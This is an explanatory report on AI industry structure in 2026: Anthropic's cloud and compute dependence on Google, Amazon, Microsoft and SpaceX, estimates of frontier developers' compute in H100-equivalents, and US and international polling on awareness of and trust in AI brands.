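Google and Amazon rent Anthropic the chips it needs. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

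Cloud providers resell Anthropic's services to many of its customers. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The providers collect these customers' payments and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

The clouds' fees seem to have risen sharply from 16 cents per dollar in 2025. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when marketplaces sold roughly $7.8 billion of Anthropic's services. If all the fees were for those sales, the clouds kept about 35 cents per dollar. Anthropic's net run rate for October would then be about $68 billion, not the $75 billion that the 2025 fee implies, but still well above OpenAI's $50 billion. Some of the increase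 may have been for other services. If none of it was, the clouds have more than doubled their share, as one might expect of partners that Anthropic can't easily do without.

Google competes with Anthropic by selling Gemini to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon competes by selling its own Nova models. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers might put their own need for computing power first, or that of rivals they have invested in. They might also learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete.

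Google's roles as supplier and competitor reinforce each other. Because Google rents out chips and also sells Gemini, Anthropic has to consider whether a delayed delivery would help a rival, rather than treating it as an ordinary supply problem. This can affect how Anthropic treats Google even if Google never threatens anything, just as US Steel seldom had to speak up to have influence in Gary, Indiana.

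But Google and Amazon would also lose a lot by cutting Anthropic off. Doing so would damage stakes worth over $300 billion and put more than $230 billion of promised spending at risk. It would also annoy their customers, more than 100,000 of whom run Claude through Amazon's model service alone, according to 程. Anthropic has some bargaining power because it buys from both companies, as well as from Microsoft and SpaceXAI. This mutual dependence makes a sudden break unlikely. Smaller pressures are more plausible, such as a higher fee, a slower delivery or a less prominent place in the marketplace.

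### Microsoft, OpenAI and the limits of independence

Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. It announced in October 2025 that it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Its stake is probably smaller now because OpenAI has since raised more money from investors. Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models, uses them in its Copilot products and develops models that compete with them. OpenAI has reduced its reliance on Microsoft by also renting computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave.

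Microsoft also has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. It bought Anthropic shares in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied the public offering, and it resells Claude. Anthropic has committed to spend $31.4 billion on computing power from Microsoft and can't cancel unless Microsoft seriously breaks the contract. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot lets programmers choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini. Microsoft can therefore profit whether a business prefers OpenAI or Anthropic.

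Links like these weaken competition even if the companies don't give each other orders. Suppose a business moves $100 of monthly spending from Gemini to Claude, bought through Google's marketplace. Google loses the $100 sale but keeps a fee of perhaps $16 to $35. Anthropic may spend part of the rest on Google's chips, and Google's stake gives it 13.4% of any increase in Anthropic's value. Google still has reason to win the customer back, but less than if the business had moved to a developer with no ties to Google. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

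Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so Google can't use them to make Anthropic withdraw a product or adopt a policy. It is therefore reasonable to treat the two as separate companies when asking who decides how Claude behaves. But counting them as fully independent overstates the number of real alternatives if the question is how hard they compete, or whether one would survive a dispute with the other.

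## Computing power used, rented and owned

Computing power, or compute, partly determines what a developer can do next. Developers need chips to test research ideas, train models and serve customers, and a shortage holds back all three. Training with more compute has also consistently produced better models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so people often expect the developer with the most compute to lead in future.

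Compute is also scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capacity this year and still not meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A developer's compute can mean the computing power it uses, rents, owns or has promised to buy. Google rents out many of the chips it owns, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all the chips they use. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed contracts for future capacity, much of which does not exist yet. A chip that Google owns and Anthropic rents counts toward Google's total for ownership and Anthropic's total for use, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

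### How 1.9 gigawatts became 1.7 million chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its total compute over time, and it did so in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power is an awkward measure because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI therefore converts power into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip:

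H100-equivalents = number of chips × (operations per second of each chip ÷ operations per second of an H100)

The operations are simple calculations on low-precision (8-bit) numbers, and an H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion of them a second. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion for OpenAI:

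1. Epoch AI starts with the 1,900 megawatts that OpenAI disclosed and adjusts it for rounding and other possible errors. The figure probably covers only computing equipment, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it includes cooling and other building power. The adjusted median is 1,950 megawatts.
2. It estimates which chips use this power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier.
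3. It works out how much computing each megawatt supports. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much work, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents.
4. It adds up the chips. The median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 890 per megawatt.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a range and recalculates the total many times with values drawn at random. Ninety per cent of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

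A second method starts with the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and divides its rate of spending at the end of the year by the price of renting a chip, which gives 1.64 million chips. The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement is reassuring. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 chips and the spending method gives 506,000.

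### Estimating the other developers

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI's main source is a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because it has promoted its compute advantage to investors (taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt, and estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

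Anthropic reportedly spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's total, but the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much computing power as OpenAI. This may be because much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or because its chips were cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana alone held the equivalent of 470,000 H100 chips, probably all or nearly all for Anthropic, which gives some support to the three-quarters figure.

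Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute by starting with everything Google owns and removing what the laboratory doesn't use. Google had bought about 4.98 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 69% of them were probably installed and running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mostly to answer business customers, and 57% of the other half:

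(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind is about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It treats Meta similarly, assuming that roughly half of Meta's running chips serve Meta Superintelligence Labs, while most of the others are used to select posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI was easier to estimate because most of its chips were in two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2.

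| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
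| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two large data centres |

OpenAI's median compute estimate is higher than DeepMind's, but each median falls well inside the other's interval. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and have the usual skewed shape, the probability that OpenAI had more compute is only about 60%. The largest source of uncertainty is how Google divides its chips, which outsiders can't determine from a more careful chip count.

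The same calculation puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in about nine cases out of ten. Epoch AI goes further and considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind" at the end of 2025. The spending figures support that view, although the two intervals overlap.

The order also depends on whether a developer's total includes the chips that cloud providers use to run its models, a choice similar to the one between gross and net revenue. Microsoft uses its own chips to run OpenAI's models for many customers, and Epoch AI probably leaves these out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to about 25%, to nearly 2.2 million. Epoch AI includes the chips that cloud providers use to run Claude in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them.

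H100-equivalents are also limited as a unit because they measure only a chip's maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic. Running an agent depends on other things too, such as how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run very different numbers of agents if one has newer chips.

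### What Google gains by owning chips

Google owned five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Meta owned about a tenth, more than OpenAI used. The five frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. Smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems that recommend videos or generate images probably used much of the rest.

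Because Google owns its chips, it can move more of them to DeepMind, an option OpenAI doesn't have. Moving another tenth of its running chips would give DeepMind about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for OpenAI. Google would have to take those chips from paying cloud customers or from its own products, such as the advertising systems that bring in most of its income. Its total stock is therefore better evidence of what it could give DeepMind in an emergency than of what DeepMind normally has.

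Google also pays less for computing because it designs its own TPU chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. Epoch AI suggests that TPUs cost Google less than half as much per unit of computing as Nvidia chips rented through a cloud provider, so comparing spending would understate DeepMind's computing power.

### Spending and commitments in 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published estimates like these for 2026, so spending is the best available guide. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to the Epoch AI analyst You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

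OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about 80% of that average, so it has probably closed much of the spending gap since 2025. It may have closed less of the gap in chips because, Rijo reported, it rented $5.0 billion of that quarter's computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. taekim had predicted this kind of problem after Anthropic planned more cautiously than OpenAI.

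Contracts give some idea of how much computing power developers will have further in the future. In September, Parekh compared Anthropic's commitments of $517 billion with OpenAI's $750 billion. Anthropic's had reached $895.4 billion by early November, but without a newer figure for OpenAI, it is unclear which company has committed more.

The totals are also hard to compare because contracts run for different lengths of time. Anthropic expects about $448 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, over two and a half times its third-quarter spending rate. If the suppliers deliver and Anthropic can pay, it will have far more compute.

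Lenders have taken some of the risk that Anthropic can't pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines two arrangements that raised nearly $50 billion for a project Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion.

In one leasing deal, a company created for the purpose can borrow up to $34.5 billion, buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of these systems, will cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last.

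The other arrangement pays for five data centres where Anthropic can run such systems. The data centres' developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion. A company called Fluidstack will rent the buildings and sublet the space to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

### Renting from a rival

In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using and a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The annual payment could be more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025.

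Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, compared with about $1.30 to $1.60 under long-term contracts in 2025. The true premium must be smaller than this comparison implies, because Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2 and chip prices have risen.

The deal makes Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other. If Anthropic lost Colossus 1 while chips are scarce, it might have to ration Claude or delay research, and it would struggle to find another 300,000 chips quickly. SpaceX would lose a very large customer but could probably find another. The shortage therefore gives SpaceX more bargaining power, especially when a contract comes up for renewal. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could negotiate lower prices on new contracts, but it would still owe the money it had already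 promised.

A developer that rents chips to a rival can also influence how fast that rival grows. For example, Google could honour every contract with Anthropic but give DeepMind the first 100,000 of its newest chips. Anthropic would still get everything it had paid for, but it might train its next model months later than it otherwise would.

Google's promise to the data-centre lenders could give it another way to influence Anthropic. At one of the five sites, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. Anthropic might then have to deal directly with Google, a rival, over the space that houses its computers. But the promise also made the loan safer, which helped Anthropic expand. Google made the promise because it benefits when more people use TPUs.

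Renting computing power to an AI developer gives the supplier little say over what the developer's models do. SpaceX can affect how many chips Anthropic has, when it gets them and what they cost. To influence how Claude answers a question about Elon Musk, SpaceX would have to threaten to withhold capacity, and Anthropic could replace at least some of that capacity through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

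SpaceX's experience also illustrates Lukes's point that having a resource isn't the same as having power. SpaceXAI had very large data centres but a smaller audience and fewer business customers than Anthropic, and its parent company chose to rent half of that compute to a rival. In October Parekh reported that SpaceX had made its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business. Renting out the chips may be making SpaceX richer while increasing Anthropic's influence over users. But SpaceX hasn't given up on its own models. In May it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

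### Research and serving customers

A developer's total compute includes chips used to serve current customers and chips used to develop future models. Suppose two developers each have a million H100-equivalents. One uses 800,000 to run a popular chatbot and 200,000 for research, while the other does the reverse. The first can serve many more people now but can run only a quarter as much research.

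Epoch AI calculated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Research and training made up about 60% of this spending, compared with about half at OpenAI. Applying these shares to the December estimates gives OpenAI about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic about 710,000. OpenAI would therefore have about 1.2 times as much computing power as Anthropic for research, compared with nearly 1.5 times as much in total. This comparison is rough because it applies shares of a full year's spending to the chips each company had at the end of the year.

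DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in central expenses in 2025, most of them apparently for AI research, and DeepMind's chips are cheap to run. Epoch AI infers, with little confidence, that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research.

Developers can change how they divide computing power between research and serving users. OpenAI could move chips from free ChatGPT users to research by limiting how many messages those users send. It would lose some of its audience and advertising, but a company that expected a research breakthrough might accept that. OpenAI could not do the same with chips that Microsoft controls and uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers.

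Outsiders usually learn late or not at all how frontier developers allocate their computing power. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish these allocations, and has released some of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If its rivals did the same, outsiders could see when one of them began moving chips from serving customers to research.

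### Whether efficiency matters more

Some developers get much more out of each chip than others. After OpenAI published data on its models, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with similar data on Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argued that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any training run.

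Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company used for training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledged that it can't see their data. Anthropic said only that most of this year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

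Efficiency has improved quickly across the whole field. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that needs less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues, cited in Barnett (2025), estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's compute lead of nearly 1.5 to one over Anthropic at the end of 2025 equalled only about four months of progress in algorithms, and its lead of 2.8 to one over SpaceXAI equalled about eleven. Better methods could therefore reverse the order of the five frontier developers fairly easily. They would be much less likely to make up for a hundredfold shortage of compute, which would take more than four years of progress at the same rate.

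DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer making up for a shortage of chips with efficiency. The final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek's most helpful techniques work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might improve efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If a small and a large developer both discovered it, the large one would gain more.

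Kaplan's figures are also about single training runs, which use only a small part of a developer's compute. Running at a third of its maximum speed, all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half. Anthropic uses most of its chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments to find better algorithms. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores).

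Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this argument with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If two developers have equally productive researchers but one has 1.5 times as much research compute, its software improves about 20% faster. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli thinks AI's share is less than half after accounting for growth in Anthropic's research compute. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that his main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

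An extra 20% is a useful but not overwhelming advantage. It could grow if AI models took over most of the research, because a developer with more chips could then run both more models and more experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour grew in proportion to compute, a developer with 1.5 times as much compute would make progress 50% faster.

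## Public trust, awareness and reputation

A developer's standing with the public can affect whether people try its products, believe its chatbot's answers and support the rules it recommends. Pollsters measure that standing in several ways, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each came first in at least one American survey in 2026.

### What pollsters ask

Awareness means only that a person has heard of a company or product. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered American voters in March 2026, asking, "Which of the following companies have you heard of?" The list included a fictional company, Moros, to catch careless answers, and only 1.8% of voters said they had heard of it.

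A preference score measures how many people choose a product over its competitors. For its *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), the polling company YouGov asked people who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they would consider, and then which one they "like/prefer using the most". Someone who likes ChatGPT and Claude almost equally still has to pick one, so a tool could be nearly everyone's second choice and score close to zero on preference.

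YouGov measures satisfaction by asking current and former users of a tool whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with it, then subtracting the dissatisfied share from the satisfied share. The score excludes people who have never tried the tool, so a product with few users can rank first.

Favourability is a general feeling for or against something, and people can have it without any experience of the thing. On 6 May, Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults, "In general, do you feel positively or negatively about AI?" *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that 37% felt positively and 37% felt negatively. A pollster can ask the same question about a company by replacing "AI" with its name.

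Reputation scores usually combine several judgements. For the Axios Harris Poll 100, pollsters asked people which two companies have the best reputation and which two have the worst. A second group then rated the companies named most often on qualities such as trust, character and business trajectory, and Harris combined the ratings into one score.

Trust is an expectation about how a company will behave, so a satisfied Claude user might still not trust Anthropic with their medical records. Morning Consult asks people how much they trust a brand "to do the right thing", and they can answer a lot, some, not much, not at all or no opinion.

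### Results by company

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. ChatGPT was the best-known AI tool, known to 90% of respondents, followed by Gemini at 83% and Claude at 51%. But among people who had heard of at least one tool, 46% had used Gemini in the past 30 days and 45% had used ChatGPT, a difference within the survey's margin of error of 2.8 points.

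Measured awareness depends on the name a survey uses. Only 15% of the voters in Alvarez and colleagues' survey had heard of "XAI", but 51% of Verasight's respondents had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". 74% of voters knew OpenAI, fewer than knew ChatGPT. People may have firm views about a chatbot without having any about the company that trains it.

In YouGov's data for February to July, 33.7% of recent AI users preferred ChatGPT, the most of any assistant, compared with 18.2% for Gemini. Claude came fifth with 6.1%, behind Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's Siri. ChatGPT's lead shrank over the period, as its share fell by 5.9 points and Gemini's rose by 6.8.

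Claude led on satisfaction in the same months. Sellers (2026), in *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*, reports net satisfaction scores of 59.3 for Claude, 53.5 for ChatGPT and 51.3 for Gemini. The largest difference was among people who had stopped using a tool, with Claude at 30.4 and ChatGPT at −2.8.

These scores also suggest how many people stayed. ChatGPT scored 72.5 among current users, so if its overall score is a simple weighted average, about 75% of the people who rated it were still using it:

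(0.75 × 72.5) + (0.25 × −2.8) ≈ 53.7

The same calculation gives about 63% for Claude, whose current users gave it a satisfaction score of 76.0. ChatGPT therefore seems to have kept more of the people who tried it, although those who left were much less happy. The satisfaction samples are small, some with little more than 530 people, so Claude's six-point lead isn't very secure.

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which rates companies in over 40 industries, had a different leader, Gemini. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), a survey of 2,711 adults, gave Gemini 76 out of 100, Copilot 74, and Claude and ChatGPT 73 each. Including former users doesn't explain YouGov's different result, because Claude also beat Gemini among YouGov's current users. The ACSI scores are close, with five points between the best and worst of six platforms.

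Anthropic, new to a 2026 reputation poll of 100 companies (The Washington Times, 2026), ranked highest among the AI developers at 15th, while OpenAI ranked 68th (Axios, 2026). For the poll, 6,226 people nominated companies in December 2025 and 18,523 gave ratings between 13 February and 3 March 2026, with a sample of about 325 for each company (Axios, 2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, received a "very good" score, while people thought less well of Meta and X, according to Sherwood News' *Which companies have the best and worst reputations according to Americans* (2026).

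In 2026, Harris removed innovation, good causes and other qualities from its scoring formula and added "relevance", meaning how meaningful and present a company is in society. A company could therefore gain points for being well known, which makes the score a less pure measure of public approval.

Gemini was the most trusted of the leading AI brands. Morning Consult surveys 700 to 5,000 people a month about each brand, and the figures below combine March and April. Gemini was also the only leading brand to gain much trust over the year, rising six points, while xAI lost 5.5 points.

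| United States, 2026 | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Gemini | Claude or Anthropic | Meta AI | Grok or xAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of it (June) | 90% | 83% | 51% | 67% | 51% | Verasight |
| Used it in the past 30 days (June) | 45% | 46% | 9% | 11% | 8% | Verasight |
| Prefer it to other tools (February–July) | 33.7% | 18.2% | 6.1% | – | – | YouGov |
| Net satisfaction (February–July) | 53.5 | 51.3 | 59.3 | – | 39.0 | Sellers |
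| Satisfaction out of 100 (March) | 73 | 76 | 73 | – | 71 | ACSI |
| Reputation rank (February–March) | 68th | – | 15th | – | – | Axios |
| Net trust (March–April) | +9 | +23 | +8 | +8 | about −2 | Laughlin |

### Anthropic's score among people who know it

Anthropic and OpenAI look almost equally trusted in the last row of the table, but far fewer people have an opinion about Anthropic. Among all American adults, 17% trusted Anthropic a lot or some, 9% trusted it not much or not at all, and 73% gave no opinion. For OpenAI the figures were 32%, 23% and 44%. Net trust is the share who trust a company minus the share who don't:

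Anthropic: 17 − 9 = +8

OpenAI: 32 − 23 = +9

About half the public has heard of Anthropic. Alvarez and colleagues put its awareness at 47% and OpenAI's at 74%. If people who haven't heard of a company give no opinion of it, dividing by awareness gives net trust among those who have:

Anthropic: 8 ÷ 0.47 ≈ +17

OpenAI: 9 ÷ 0.74 ≈ +12

This calculation puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI without any change in opinion of either company. However, it mixes a survey of adults with one of registered voters, and rounding could account for much of the gap. Morning Consult's own data give a safer comparison, with Anthropic at about +30 and OpenAI at about +16 among respondents who had an opinion.

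Adjusting for awareness doesn't always change the order. YouGov asked recent AI users whether each tool provides accurate or inaccurate information. Claude's net score was 14.4 among all these users and 24.3 among the 59.3% who had heard of it. ChatGPT's score was 30.3, and because 94.3% had heard of it, the same adjustment raises its score only to about 32. Claude is then 8 points behind ChatGPT instead of 16.

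Awareness also helps explain Anthropic's high place in the Harris ranking. Harris lets people rate only companies they are at least somewhat familiar with, so the many Americans who had never heard of Anthropic couldn't pull its score towards the middle.

The score among all adults is better evidence of a company's present influence, because people who have never heard of Anthropic won't take its advice. The score among people who know Anthropic might indicate how others will react when they hear of it, but those who know it now aren't typical of the public. Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among voters with postgraduate degrees than among those with no education beyond high school, and 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. Morning Consult found that college graduates trust AI brands considerably more than other adults. Anthropic's score among people who know it could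 therefore fall as it becomes better known.

### Trust in the industry as a whole

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 33% had at least some confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 59% had little or none. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none.

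Young adults are especially doubtful of AI company leaders. More than three in four people aged 18 to 34 said they did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to a CNBC survey reported in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Anthropic has a good reputation among people who know the company, but that evidently doesn't guarantee trust in its CEO.

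Survey results differ on whether trust is falling. In Pew Research Center's survey, the share with at least some confidence was almost the same in 2026 as in August 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%, after two years of improvement. Morning Consult's average for ten AI brands also rose until October 2025 and then fell. Pew did not run a survey between its two dates, so it could have missed a similar rise and fall.

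The largest of these surveys was published by an AI developer, Anthropic (2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Of these, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% for both the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

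Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its own industry look untrustworthy, although distrust of AI companies supports the mandatory outside testing it recommends in the same report. The 15% figure applies to AI companies in general, not to Anthropic specifically. The large sample keeps the margin of error to 0.6 points either way, but it can't correct for any bias from the question's wording.

Wording makes a big difference. When Morning Consult asked in May who can be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score of −14 and the federal government −28. Anthropic's question was about who should be trusted with decisions. Many Americans seem to doubt that the government handles AI well but still prefer it to the companies as a decision-maker. In Verasight's survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15% chose the companies.

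### Differences between parties and countries

Republicans now trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. Morning Consult found that average net trust in AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026 but stayed near 18 among Republicans. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the divide partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and partly to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI.

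Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only one point. Earlier in the year, it had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That may have won it support among Democrats who dislike the rest of the industry, but the Harris results alone can't establish the cause.

The parties are closer on regulation. Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do, but in Anthropic's survey 68% of Republicans still wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 79% of Democrats.

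Differences between countries are much larger. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries:

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80.4 |
| India | 72.5 |
| Brazil | 55.5 |
| Germany | 21.8 |
| Japan | 21.0 |
| United States | 18.0 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 |
| Canada | 3.0 |

Trust in ChatGPT also rose over the year in most of the countries for which Morning Consult reports a trend, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. People in different countries use answer scales differently, so the gap between India's and Canada's scores may overstate the real difference in trust. Still, a developer that polls poorly in the United States may have a much better reputation among most of its users worldwide.

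In the United States, ChatGPT's score of 18 is twice that of its maker, OpenAI. In Japan, a parent company's name may help its product. Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind that Morning Consult tracks there, and Laughlin thinks this has helped Gemini grow.

British users agree with Americans on some questions. In YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), ChatGPT led on preference with 30.0%. Claude led on satisfaction with 56.2, ten points ahead of Gemini, according to Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*.

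### How trust and use are related

People who use AI a lot tend to trust AI companies more. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted every institution they were asked about, including AI companies, more than other Americans did. Using AI may reassure people, or trusting people may be quicker to try new products. The heavy users were also younger and more likely to have a degree, so a difference such as age or education may explain both their use and their trust.

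Age complicates the pattern because the age group that uses ChatGPT most is also one of the least trusting. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) shows that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. Gallup found that only 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier. Generation Z also had the lowest trust in AI brands of any generation in Morning Consult's data.

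Use and trust have also moved in different directions over time. In Morning Consult's surveys, the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in AI brands also rose at first, peaking at about 12 in October 2025, but then fell to 8.5 while use kept growing. In Japan, trust and use rose together.

Verasight's survey shows directly that many people use tools they don't trust. About 69% of adults had used an AI tool in the past 30 days, but only 45% agreed that they trust AI tools to give them accurate information. Even if everyone who trusted the tools had used one, the remaining users would be:

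69% − 45% = 24%

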